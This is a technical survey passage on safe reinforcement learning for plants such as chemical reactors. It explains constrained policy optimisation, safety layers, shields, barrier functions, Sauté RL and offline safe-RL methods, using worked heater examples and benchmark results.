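Cone-constrained policy optimisation (CCPO) is meant to improve reward and safety in the same step. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) replaces the expected cost with a learned risk score between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the score of a state is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a state scores 0.90 if the first violation is ten steps away, 0.37 if it is 100 steps away, and 0 if the policy never violates the limit from that state. The full version also counts how severe a violation is.

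The direction that raises reward and the direction that lowers risk conflict when they are more than 90 degrees apart. If the first is $(3, 0)$ and the second is $(-0.5, 0.87)$, their sum, $(2.5, 0.87)$, increases risk because the reward gradient is three times as long. CCPO removes from each direction the part that opposes the other, which leaves $(2.25, 1.30)$ and $(0, 0.87)$. It then weights the two so that they contribute equally, and the resulting step, $(0.56, 0.97)$, raises reward and lowers risk. All steps that combine the two corrected directions with positive weights lie in a cone, which gives the method its name.

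Hao and colleagues proved that with exact gradients and a small enough step, every such update raises the reward and lowers the risk. With sampled gradients, the guarantee holds only as far as the estimates are accurate. If the reward and risk directions are almost exactly opposed, CCPO follows the risk direction alone. This always happens in the one-parameter example. Because CCPO does not use a budget, it would keep cutting the cost there even at 20, which is already below the budget of 25.

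In a simulated braking task with a known optimum, CCPO and CPO both stopped in time from all 15 starting positions. CCPO's driving cost was on average 1.05% above the optimum, while CPO's was 39% above. Hao and colleagues then ran four navigation tasks with five seeds each. The table gives the violation rate followed by the return.

| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
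| CCPO | 4.9%, 23.7 | 0.5%, 28.6 | 0.3%, 25.1 | 4.5%, 13.9 |
| CPO | 50.2%, 22.4 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 4.8%, 25.7 | 26.1%, 17.7 |
| FOCOPS | 61.8%, 9.2 | 62.4%, 13.1 | 7.8%, 9.9 | 8.1%, 1.9 |
| CUP | 41.1%, 21.0 | 16.5%, −1.4 | 2.1%, 17.5 | 15.2%, 4.0 |
| P3O | 17.4%, 6.8 | 12.6%, 7.8 | 1.8%, 18.2 | 7.3%, 0.6 |

CCPO lost little reward on the first three tasks. On RacecarGoal it earned 22% less reward than CPO but had about a sixth as many violations. An off-policy method that also learns which states are safe earned 7% more than CCPO on CarGoal, but its violation rate was 6.6%.

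The comparison somewhat favors CCPO because it is designed to minimize risk, while CPO, FOCOPS, CUP and P3O are designed to meet a budget, which can permit some violations. CPO's results show how much the target matters. When Wagner and colleagues tested CPO with a budget of zero on a harder version of PointGoal, it was so cautious that its reward was negative. In this comparison, it earned nearly as much reward as CCPO and violated the limit ten times as often.

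## Enforcing limits at every step

Most of the methods described so far constrain an average, so a policy can comply and still overheat the reactor for some minutes in some batches. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) observed the same problem in a simulated double pendulum, where CPO and a Lagrangian method met the budget on average by offsetting high costs from some starting positions with low costs from others.

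In principle, a budget of zero closes this gap, because a nonnegative cost can average zero only if violations have probability zero. But a learner approaches zero gradually, and it learns from its violations. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent penalized for unsafe states has to enter them often enough for the penalty to spread through its value estimates. The state-dependent multipliers described earlier have the same problem. To prevent the first violation, a controller needs information from another source, such as logged data, a model of the plant or a policy that is already safe.

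### The linear safety layer

Dalal and colleagues add a safety filter to the end of the policy network. The filter predicts the limited quantity one step ahead and, if the proposed action would break the limit, changes the action just enough to stay within it. The method is meant for systems such as data-centre cooling and robots, where temperatures and positions respond smoothly to the controls.

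If $\bar{c}(s)$ is the present temperature, the predicted temperature after action $a$ is

$$\bar{c}(s') \approx \bar{c}(s) + g(s)^{\top}a.$$

A neural network outputs $g(s)$, the number of degrees that one unit of each control adds in state $s$. Its training is ordinary regression on recorded transitions, and the engineer does not need to know what policy produced them. With $a_0$ for the proposed action and $d$ for the limit, the corrected action solves

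$$\min_a\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar{c}(s) + g(s)^{\top}a \le d.$$

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $a = a_0 - \lambda\, g(s)$. If the proposed action would break the limit, the smallest sufficient change brings the prediction exactly to $d$. Substituting the expression for $a$ into the constraint then gives the multiplier:

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{\bar{c}(s) + g(s)^{\top}a_0 - d}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\Big).$$

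Suppose a heater adds 2 degrees per unit, the temperature is 92 and the limit is 95. A proposed setting of 3 units would bring the temperature to 98. The multiplier is $(92 + 6 - 95)/4 = 0.75$, so the corrected setting is $3 - 0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$ units, and the temperature reaches exactly 95. If the plant also has a coolant valve that removes 1 degree per unit, the layer reduces the heater to 1.8 units and opens the valve by 0.6 units, which also gives 95.

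The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of $g$. The table gives an example in which one heater's true effect is 2 degrees per unit and the policy proposes 3 units.

| Estimated degrees per unit | Predicted temperature | Setting after correction | Actual temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 98 | 1.5 | 95 |
| 1.5 | 96.5 | 2 | 96 |
| 1 | 95 | 3 | 98 |

Plant records can produce this kind of underestimate. If operators add heat mainly when the feed is cold, the records show a smaller temperature rise per unit of heat than the heater causes, unless the state includes the feed temperature. Dalal and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting data with random actions, which few plants would allow.

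The formula also predicts no change when the heater is off. If the reaction adds 1 degree a minute, the corrected setting of 1.5 units brings the temperature to 96 degrees. Adding a term for this drift would lower the setting to 1 unit. Delays are harder to handle. If the heater takes two minutes to affect the temperature, the estimated one-minute effect is close to zero, and the layer leaves almost any setting unchanged. Dalal and colleagues restrict their claim to systems where changing the action over one or a few steps can prevent a violation, and they set the limit slightly inside the true one to allow for inertia.

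In their simulations, an object moved within a bounded region and had to keep its distance from the edges. They collected 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, trained the layer on them, then trained the policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy method whose policy outputs a single action. They report no violations during the policy's training, but this excludes violations during data collection, when an episode ended whenever the object broke a limit. A plant with suitable records might be able to train the layer on those instead of causing new violations.

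*Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* notes that the correction can also bias the policy gradient if the policy draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution. The gradient formula assumes that the plant receives the action the policy proposes, but the policy may propose 3 units while the plant receives 1.5.

### Several limits at once

With several limits, Dalal and colleagues compute a multiplier for each and apply only the correction with the largest one. They justify this by assuming that at most one limit is binding at the corrected action, but that assumption is not enough to justify the rule. Suppose each unit of heat also raises the pressure by 0.1 bar, and the pressure is 0.2 bar below its limit. The right setting is still 1.5 units, at which only the temperature limit is binding. But the proposed 3 units would break both limits, and the pressure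 multiplier is $(0.3 - 0.2)/0.01 = 10$, compared with 0.75 for temperature. The rule therefore corrects only for pressure and sets the heater to 2 units, which raises the temperature to 96, above its limit.

The proof does not cover this case because it evaluates the multipliers of the non-binding limits at the corrected action, while the formula uses the proposed action. The result also depends on the choice of units. If pressure is measured in hundredths of a bar, its multiplier is 0.1 and the rule gives the right answer. A quadratic-program solver avoids the problem by handling all the limits together, but it needs more computation for each action.

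If the limits conflict, no solver can satisfy them all. For example, if the product needs at least 2 units of heat, no setting also keeps the temperature at 95. Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* when they extended the layer to several agents. Their version allows violations but penalizes each unit of excess. If the penalty weight is larger than every multiplier, the layer gives the same answer as before whenever the limits are compatible. For the heater with only the temperature limit, any weight above 0.75 is enough.

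When the limits conflict, the weights determine which one the layer violates. With a weight of 10 on each degree of excess and 10 on each missing unit of heat, the layer chooses 1.5 units and the product gets too little heat. If the second weight is raised to 30, the layer chooses 2 units and the temperature reaches 96. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues report that the soft version dramatically reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

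### Action masks and shields

For a controller with a short list of actions, an action mask gives every forbidden action a probability of zero and rescales the rest. If the policy chooses high, medium and low heat with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking high heat changes the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Masks suit explicit limits, such as a transmitter's maximum power. For an implicit limit, the engineer has to train a classifier on past violations or predict each action's effect with a model.

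A mask that checks one step ahead can let the system reach a state where every action is unsafe. A shield also blocks actions that lead into such states. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first compute $\beta(s)$, the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$. It is 1 in unsafe states and elsewhere satisfies

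$$\beta(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s').$$

The usual method solves this equation by updating $\beta$ repeatedly, starting from zero, so it underestimates the risk if it stops early. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use algorithms that produce an upper bound on $\beta$. Their shield adds to the state a risk allowance $q$, which starts at the permitted probability $p$. For each action, the policy also assigns a new allowance to each possible next state. The average of these allowances must not exceed $q$, and no state's allowance may be less than its $\beta$.

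Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.01 when the reactor is warm and 0.3 when it is hot. High heat makes a warm reactor hot with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it warm, so it needs an allowance of $0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.039$. With $q = 0.05$, the shield permits it. If the policy's next allowance is 0.3 in the hot state, it can be at most 0.022 in the warm state. That is too little for another minute of high heat, but the policy can choose high heat with a probability of about 0.42 and the safest setting otherwise.

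Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy in the shield reaches an unsafe state with probability at most $p$, both during and after training. The bound applies to each run separately, so with $p = 0.05$, a training period of 1,000 runs could include about 50 unsafe ones without violating it. Setting $p = 0$ rules out unsafe runs, provided some policy can avoid them entirely. The proof requires a finite number of states and known transition probabilities for everything that affects safety, so only the reward is learned without a model.

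Model predictive shielding uses a model during operation instead. Before each learned action, it checks whether a backup policy could keep the system safe afterwards. If not, it runs the backup policy in place of that action. *MAMPS* (2019) applies this to groups of simulated agents. With four agents and four obstacles, a learned policy with a collision penalty kept agents safe less than half the time. With the shield, all agents stayed safe in all 500 test episodes but reached their goals less often.

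In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) build a shield from recorded transitions when the transition probabilities are unknown. They assume each probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. The engineer supplies the features and an initial set of states, along with actions that keep the system in that set with high probability. The algorithm estimates how likely each action is to keep the system in the set and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. If the requirement is 0.99, an estimate of 0.995 with a margin of 0.01 gives only 0.985, so the shield blocks the action. If more data reduce the margin to 0.003 and the estimate stays the same, the result is 0.992 and the shield permits the action.

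In this way the safe set can grow as data accumulate. Hashimoto and colleagues certify each enlarged set with fresh data, because a set found by searching one dataset may look safe on that dataset by chance. If the features cannot represent the plant, the certificate is invalid. How long the guarantee lasts also matters, because a small risk each minute adds up over a long batch, as it does with a per-minute chance constraint.

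### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h(s)$ is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter permits an action only if

$$h(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1,$$

so each step can use up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining distance to the limit. For the heater, $h$ can be 95 minus the temperature. At 92 degrees with $\alpha = 0.5$, the next temperature may be at most 93.5, which allows 0.75 units of heat. The following limit is 94.25, and the temperature approaches 95 without crossing it.

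With $\alpha = 1$, this is the same condition that the linear safety layer imposes. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the controller more cautious but more tolerant of model error. If the filter estimates the heater's effect as 1.5 degrees per unit instead of the true 2, it allows 1 unit at $\alpha = 0.5$, and the temperature reaches 94. In this example, the limit holds if the true effect is at most twice the estimate.

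The engineer has to find a function $h$ that always leaves at least one permitted action. For a heater with stored heat, $h$ must depend on the temperature's rate of change as well as the temperature itself, because the temperature can keep rising after the heater switches off. Sootla and colleagues note that methods based on control theory make strong assumptions, such as partial knowledge of the model or an initial safe policy. Using a barrier function requires predicting $h(s')$, so a learner that uses one is only partly model-free.

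### Lyapunov constraints and backward value functions

Some methods impose a condition at every step but still guarantee only an expected total. Lyapunov methods, which Chow and colleagues developed in 2018 and 2019, use a function $L(s)$ as an allowance for future cost. Without discounting, the condition in each state is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[c(s,a) + L(s')\big] \le L(s).$$

If $L$ is never negative and starts at or below the budget, adding up these conditions shows that the expected total cost is within budget. Suppose $L(s)$ is 4.8 minutes and an action adds 1 minute of overheating. The action is acceptable if the expected allowance afterwards is 3.5 minutes, because the sum is 4.5, but not if the allowance is 4.2, because the sum is 5.2. Constructing $L$ usually requires an initial policy that meets the budget. *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*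 also lists as a drawback that a linear program must be solved at every interaction step. Critics can estimate the costs without a transition model, but errors in their estimates weaken the guarantee.

Satija, Amortila and Pineau's 2020 method trains a backward value function, which estimates the average cost the policy has accumulated by the time it reaches a state. An ordinary cost critic estimates the cost still to come. If the backward estimate is 3 minutes of overheating and the budget is 4.8, the expected future cost of the policy's actions can be at most 1.8. This gives a separate constraint in each state without a model of the plant. However, the backward estimate averages over all the ways of reaching the state. One batch may arrive there with no overheating and another with 10 minutes of it, but the method allows both the same future cost.

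### Recovery policies

A recovery policy takes over when the estimated risk is too high and returns the system to safer states, so the task policy can explore freely elsewhere. The recovery policy may be an existing PID controller, or the learner may train one along with a critic that predicts failures.

The recovery policy has to take over while recovery is still possible. If stored heat raises the reactor's temperature by another 2.5 degrees after the heater switches off, a handover at 94 degrees leads to a peak of 96.5. To stay below 95, the handover has to happen before the temperature reaches 92.5. A learned risk critic may not estimate this threshold accurately until it has data from late handovers, so learning the recovery policy can itself cause violations. Hashimoto and colleagues note that many physical systems have no reliable recovery controller or reset mechanism. An engineer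 who provides a known recovery controller and a conservative threshold is supplying knowledge of the plant, even if the software contains no explicit model.

### Sauté RL: the remaining budget as part of the state

Sauté RL applies the limit to the total cost of each run instead of the average over runs. Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state, so a policy can act more cautiously as it shrinks. Once the budget is negative, a large penalty $n$ replaces the ordinary reward at every step. The method needs no model. It changes only the learning environment, so an engineer can combine it with PPO, TRPO, SAC or another algorithm.

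Including the budget in the state can make a large difference. In the double pendulum, a policy trained with the penalty but unable to observe the budget became too cautious and left much of the budget unused. A policy that can observe the budget can also adapt to a new one, which would be useful on a plant that occasionally tightens its limits. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with random budgets between 5 and 100, then tested them at 40, 60 and 80 without retraining. These policies complied at least as reliably as policies trained only on a budget of 60.

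They also compared Sauté TRPO with other methods on Car Goal, where a simulated car starts at a random position and has to reach a goal near a fixed unsafe region. They set the budget to about 20, the average cost of an unconstrained policy.

| Method | Return | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained TRPO | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
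| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR-constrained TRPO | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |

CPO and PID-Lagrangian met their constraint, with mean costs below 20, but their worst 1% of runs cost at least 73 and 83 respectively. Sauté reduced the 99% quantile of cost to zero. Its return was slightly lower, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. Some runs still incurred cost, since the mean was 0.22. At most 1% of runs did, so those runs cost at least 22 on average, slightly more than the budget.

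The comparison somewhat favors Sauté because Sootla and colleagues searched for good settings for it but ran CPO with its defaults, though they also put considerable effort into tuning PID-Lagrangian. On a simulated reaching arm with a budget of 10, Sauté with default settings had a 99% quantile of 9.12, compared with 13.18 for CPO and 10.94 for PID-Lagrangian.

Sauté's theorem promises that the total cost stays within budget "almost surely", which means with probability 1. This depends on several assumptions:

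- With an infinite penalty, some policy must have a finite expected loss. Gaussian noise in the reactor's temperature would rule this out, because every policy would have some chance, however small, of exhausting the budget.
- The learner must find an optimal policy for the infinite penalty. In practice, it trains an imperfect network with a finite one. If $n = 200$ and breaking the budget in the last minute would earn 1 extra unit of reward, the policy gains by taking the risk whenever its probability is below 0.5%.
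- The supporting theory also assumes bounded, nonnegative costs for each finite $n$, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transition probabilities that vary continuously.

Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of bad runs in the double pendulum, but values of 10,000 and above increased it again, probably because of numerical problems. The guarantee also covers only the total, so a budget of 20 permits some unsafe steps in every run. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not address violations during training, because the policy learns from exceeding the budget.

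### Whether only a person can prevent every violation

*Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* found in 2021 that only human intervention prevented every violation of implicit limits during training. Later work shows that protection can come from other sources, but each also brings in knowledge that a model-free learner lacks.

| Method | Information required | What it limits | Model-free? |
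|---|---|---|---|
| Linear safety layer | Logged transitions | Next step | Partly |
| Action mask | List or classifier of forbidden actions | Next step | Yes, unless a model identifies them |
| Probabilistic shield | Transition probabilities relevant to safety | Chance of any violation in a run | Partly |
| Shield learned from data | Features and an initial safe set | Chance of leaving the set | Partly |
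| Control barrier function | Effect of actions on the barrier | Every step | Partly |
| Lyapunov constraint | Initial policy within budget | Expected total | Yes, with learned critics |
| Backward value function | Estimates of past and future cost | Expected total | Yes |
| Recovery policy | Working fallback or data on failures | Estimated risk | Depends on the fallback |
| Sauté RL | Cost signal and budget | Total in each run | Yes |

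Some prior knowledge is necessary because past records alone cannot show whether an untried action is safe. Suppose a reactor has never used more than 2 units of heat. A third unit might add another 2 degrees or start a runaway reaction, and the records are consistent with both. A learner that tries the third unit will fail if it starts a runaway reaction, while one that never tries it will miss the extra reward if it is harmless. An assumption about how sharply the reactor's behavior can change would help the learner judge which outcome to expect. A person who blocks the action contributes a similar assumption from experience and can also be wrong.

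With known safety dynamics, the probabilistic shield can guarantee zero violations when $p = 0$ is achievable. The data-driven shield starts with less information, but its guarantee is weaker and holds with high probability for a certified set. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) start from an approximate model, a bound on its error and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. They describe safety without prior knowledge as generally ill-posed.

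Their algorithm, SBSRL, samples many possible models of the system and keeps all of them throughout training. As data accumulate, it clips each model's predictions to the range the data still support. It accepts a policy only if the predicted cost is within a tightened budget under every sampled model. If at least one sample is close enough to the true system, the real cost is also within budget. Vignola and colleagues prove that this holds in every training episode with high probability. The guarantee covers the expected total cost of each episode, but not the cost of a single run or step.

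The proof also demands great accuracy over long runs. If the closest sample differs from the true system by at most $\zeta$, the budget has to shrink by

$$\Delta_{\zeta} = \zeta\,\sqrt{d_x}\;\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the length of the run, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. For a 480-minute batch with two state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per minute and a budget of 4.8, $\zeta$ has to be below about 0.0015% of $\sigma_w$, or nothing remains of the budget. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples than the theory requires were enough in practice.

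In a hardware test, SBSRL drove a remote-controlled race car around a stack of tyres, making 60 control decisions a second, too many for a person to check. The initial policy and model came from recorded drives. Over three repetitions, SBSRL earned more reward than the initial policy and kept the collision cost within its limit throughout online training. A version that applied the limit only to the average prediction had higher costs. The car used an ensemble of neural networks instead of the statistical model in the proof, so the test is evidence that the approach can work on hardware, but the formal guarantee does not apply.

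## Learning from logged data without experiments on the plant

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on recorded data, so training cannot overheat a reactor or delay a packet. The danger comes when a policy that has never controlled the plant takes over. The approach suits plants that have long records and where experiments are too risky. Recording one transition a minute for five years yields 2.6 million transitions, and engineers have already used plant records to train controllers for data-centre cooling and thermal power plants. Power grids also produce plenty of measurements, but Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, found that learning on real equipment is rare outside low-risk settings such as building energy management.

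### What plant records leave out

Operators keep a plant away from its limits, so its records contain little evidence about where violations begin. If the limit is 95 °C and operators hold a reactor between 85 °C and 92 °C, thousands of hours of data cover that band and almost none cover 94 °C. The few excursions on record may come from start-ups or faults, when the plant behaved unusually. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* that thin coverage near the limit can make a learned policy either too cautious or unsafe.

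A PID controller always responds to the same errors with the same setting, so the records also contain no evidence of what a different setting would have done.

### Errors on actions nobody has tried

Suppose each unit of heat warms the reactor by 2 degrees, and operators never used more than 1 unit at 92 °C, so every recorded cost there is zero. A cost critic fitted to those records may also predict a cost near zero for 3 units, although they would take the reactor to 98 °C. If the reward rose with heat in the records, the reward critic may predict that it keeps rising, and the policy then learns to choose 3 units. An offline learner can't correct this mistake because it never tries the action on the plant, whereas an online learner would discover it at the first attempt.

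Errors also accumulate, because the critic builds each estimate on its estimate for the next step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of −0.01 at every step adds up to −1. The rule that allows overheating in 1% of minutes has a discounted budget of 1.0, so this error would make a policy that overheats in 2% of minutes appear to comply.

Underestimating cost is worse than overestimating reward. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru et al., 2022) explains that reward estimates may only need to rank actions correctly, whereas the algorithm compares the cost estimate itself with the limit. A reward critic that overestimates every action by 20 leaves the ranking unchanged, but a cost critic that underestimates every action by 1 can let a policy with a cost limit of 1 incur a cost of 2. Overestimating the reward of a single action can still lead to a worse policy, but if the cost estimates are right, the plant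 loses production and stays within its limits.

### Why reweighting whole runs fails

Importance weighting estimates a new policy's cost from old runs without a critic. It multiplies the cost of each run by

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_b$ is the logged controller. The plant's transition probabilities cancel, so the method needs no model. But if the logged controller chose an action with probability 0.1 and the new policy does so with probability 0.9, the ratio is 9. Ten such steps give one run a weight of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion.

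Importance sampling estimates a new policy's cost from logged runs by weighting each run by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the logged controller. Suppose the log holds 10,000 ten-step runs with two possible actions at each step, and every run costs 20. At each step, the logged controller chooses the new policy's preferred action 10% of the time, while the new policy chooses it 90% of the time. The logged controller would produce a run of only preferred actions once in ten billion attempts, while the new policy would produce it 35% of the time. The estimate is correct on average only because runs that almost no log contains get enormous weights. About nine times in ten, no run in the log has seven or more preferred actions. The weights in such logs average about 0.013 instead of 1, so the estimated cost is about 0.26 instead of 20, and the policy looks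 safe. Dividing by the total weight corrects the scale, but one or two runs then determine most of the result.

The method may not work at all on a log from a PID controller. The controller chooses its own setting with probability 1 and every other setting with probability 0, so the log contains no runs in which it acted as a different policy would.

### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

One simple approach trains a cost critic, adds a Lagrange multiplier and keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior. Chemingui and colleagues (2025) report in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that offline Lagrangian methods are unstable in practice, and either oscillate or learn policies that get almost no reward.

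The two requirements can also conflict. Suppose the cost limit is 20, and half the records come from a policy with a cost of 10 and half from one with a cost of 50. A policy that closely matches the data will have a cost of around 30. Deleting the unsafe half removes the conflict but also removes the transitions with the highest rewards. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) introduces CPQ, which keeps all the data and treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe.

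1. It raises the cost estimates of unfamiliar actions above the budget $d$, to a target of $1.5d$. To recognise these actions, it uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded action into a short code and reconstructs it. Unfamiliar actions produce unusual codes.
2. It trains the reward critic to ignore future reward from any action whose estimated cost exceeds the budget:

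$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, \mathbb{1}\big[Q_c(s',a') \le d\big]\, Q_r(s',a').$$

3. It trains the policy to maximise $Q_r$, again counting any action over the budget as zero.

In the reactor example, the cost estimate for 3 units of heat rises from near 0 to 1.5, above the budget of 1.0. An estimated future reward of 60 then counts as 0, so training no longer steers the policy toward that setting. This works only if rewards are never negative, as the paper assumes. If the reward were minus the energy bill, zero would be the best score, and training would steer the policy toward the forbidden actions. An engineer would first have to add a constant to the rewards.

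Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots with a limit on motor torque. Each dataset had two million transitions, half from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ met the limit and earned more reward than two offline methods with Lagrange multipliers. In one of those methods, the multipliers for cost and for closeness to the data kept rising in turn until the reward had little influence. CPQ sometimes stayed well below the limit because it misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, a related method from 2025, uses critics that assign unfamiliar actions a higher cost and a lower reward.

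### Correcting the distribution of visits

COptiDICE, the method of Lee and colleagues, avoids multiplying ratios over a whole run. It gives each state and action a single weight: how often the new policy would visit that pair, divided by how often the pair appears in the data. Suppose the reactor spent 10% of recorded minutes on high heat, with a violation rate of 5%, and 90% on low heat, with a rate of 0.2%. A new policy that uses high heat 40% of the time gets weights of 4 and 0.67. Its estimated violation rate is

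$$0.1 \times 4 \times 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.67 \times 0.002 \approx 0.021,$$

about twice a 1% limit.

The algorithm finds the weights and the policy together. It starts from the linear program for CMDPs and adds a penalty of strength $\alpha$ for departing from the data. If the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, the best weight is

$$w(s,a) = \max\Big(0,\; 1 + \frac{e(s,a)}{\alpha}\Big),$$

where $e$ is the action's advantage after subtracting the price of its cost. An advantage of 2 gives a weight of 3 at $\alpha = 1$ and 1.5 at $\alpha = 4$, so a larger $\alpha$ keeps the policy closer to the records.

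Lee and colleagues found that keeping the estimated cost within budget could still lead to violations in use, so they constrain an upper bound on the cost instead. To compute it, the algorithm shifts emphasis among the recorded transitions to make the estimated cost as high as possible, within a set distance of the original data. This allows for sampling noise but takes the weights as given, so an error in the weights can still make the bound too low. Reweighting also cannot supply transitions that the plant never recorded.

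### Learning which states are still recoverable

A recovery policy has to take over before a violation becomes unavoidable. Feasibility methods learn where that point lies by looking for states from which some policy can satisfy the limit at every future step. They learn the value

$$V_h(s) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_{t}\, h(s_t),$$

where $h$ is positive during a violation and negative otherwise. A state is feasible if $V_h(s) \le 0$. FISOR, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the policy for reward in feasible states and to reduce violations elsewhere. FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, does the same with a faster policy network. Before each action, FOCAL generates several candidates, discards those it predicts to be unsafe and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. If none looks safe, it takes the least hazardous.

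Offline, both methods approximate the minimum using only recorded actions, so a state may look infeasible because the records lack the action that would have prevented a violation. Records without violations cause the opposite problem. FOCAL sets $h$ to −1 for every safe step and 25 for every violation, so it would learn −1 everywhere from such records and treat every state as safe. Setting $h$ to the temperature minus 95 would at least preserve how close each run came to the limit.

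### Asking a sequence model for a low cost

The constrained decision transformer (CDT), from 2023, treats control as sequence prediction. It learns to predict the next recorded action from the recent history and the reward and cost still to come. To use it, the engineer sets targets for both, such as a reward of 300 and a cost of 5, and can change the cost target without retraining.

The model may learn to repeat actions that avoided violations only by luck. Suppose high heat earns more than low heat but causes a violation in half of all runs. Every recorded run with a high reward and no violations used high heat and was lucky. A model given that combination as its target will choose high heat and cause violations half the time. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add learned reward and cost estimates to the training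 objective to favor actions that are good on average. They report better results than strong competing methods on 38 tasks, and their policies adapted to new cost limits without retraining. Their theory assumes nearly deterministic systems, where luck matters little.

### Staying within safe behavior

Safe-Support Q-learning, which Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, published in April, learns only from behavior that is assumed to be safe. Its value target is

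$$y = r + \gamma \lambda \ln \sum_{a'} \pi_b(a' \mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a')/\lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how strongly the target favors the logged controller's choices. Suppose that controller chose low heat 99% of the time, and the critic gives low heat a value of 10 but wrongly gives high heat a value of 20. The target in ordinary Q-learning would use 20. With $\lambda = 5$, the new target uses 10.3, and the resulting policy chooses high heat 7% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the target uses 15.4 and the policy chooses high heat over 99% of the time, so protection against the critic's error depends on matching $\lambda$ to the scale of the rewards.

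Lim and colleagues tested the method on a 16-square grid with holes and on balancing a pole on a cart, where a tilt beyond 9 degrees counted as unsafe. When the method could choose only between left and right, it learned to balance the pole perfectly, while most competing methods failed or were unstable. In the setting most like a plant, with continuous force and a controller estimated from recorded data, it was too cautious and performed poorly. At most reward levels, it had fewer unsafe episodes than the alternatives, but it did not eliminate them.

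In *Offline constrained policy optimization with safe anchoring* (September 2026), Hou, Huang and colleagues extract a distribution of safe actions from the data and keep policy updates within it. Their method was safe in every environment they tested from two simulated robot suites, Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym. Its average constraint cost was 24% lower than the best competing method's. However, if two policies are both within the cost limit, the one with the higher reward is usually preferable, even if its cost is higher.

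Their theory bounds the worst-case cost relative to the logged policy. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) similarly proves, under stated assumptions, that a policy kept close enough to the logged one will be at least as safe. Neither result ensures that the new policy stays within the safety limit if the operators exceeded it in the logged data.

### The standard datasets

Most of these comparisons use Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), a collection of recorded runs from Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. None of the three simulates an industrial plant or a communication network. Keswani and colleagues compared methods on 26 DSRL tasks. The table gives the average reward, scaled so that 0 is the worst run in the data and 1 is the best, followed by the average cost as a multiple of the limit.

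| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the data | 0.49, 7.67 | 0.72, 10.58 | 0.40, 3.21 |
| CPQ | 0.05, 11.51 | 0.32, 5.28 | −0.06, 0.24 |
| COptiDICE | 0.32, 6.96 | 0.55, 7.64 | 0.63, 10.26 |
| CDT | 0.61, 3.65 | 0.63, 2.09 | 0.25, 1.45 |
| FISOR | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.70 |

Only FISOR and FOCAL met the average limit on every task. FOCAL achieved higher reward than FISOR on the robot tasks but not in driving, where its constraint cost was also higher. CPQ performed much worse than in its original tests, and in driving it met the limit by achieving almost no reward.

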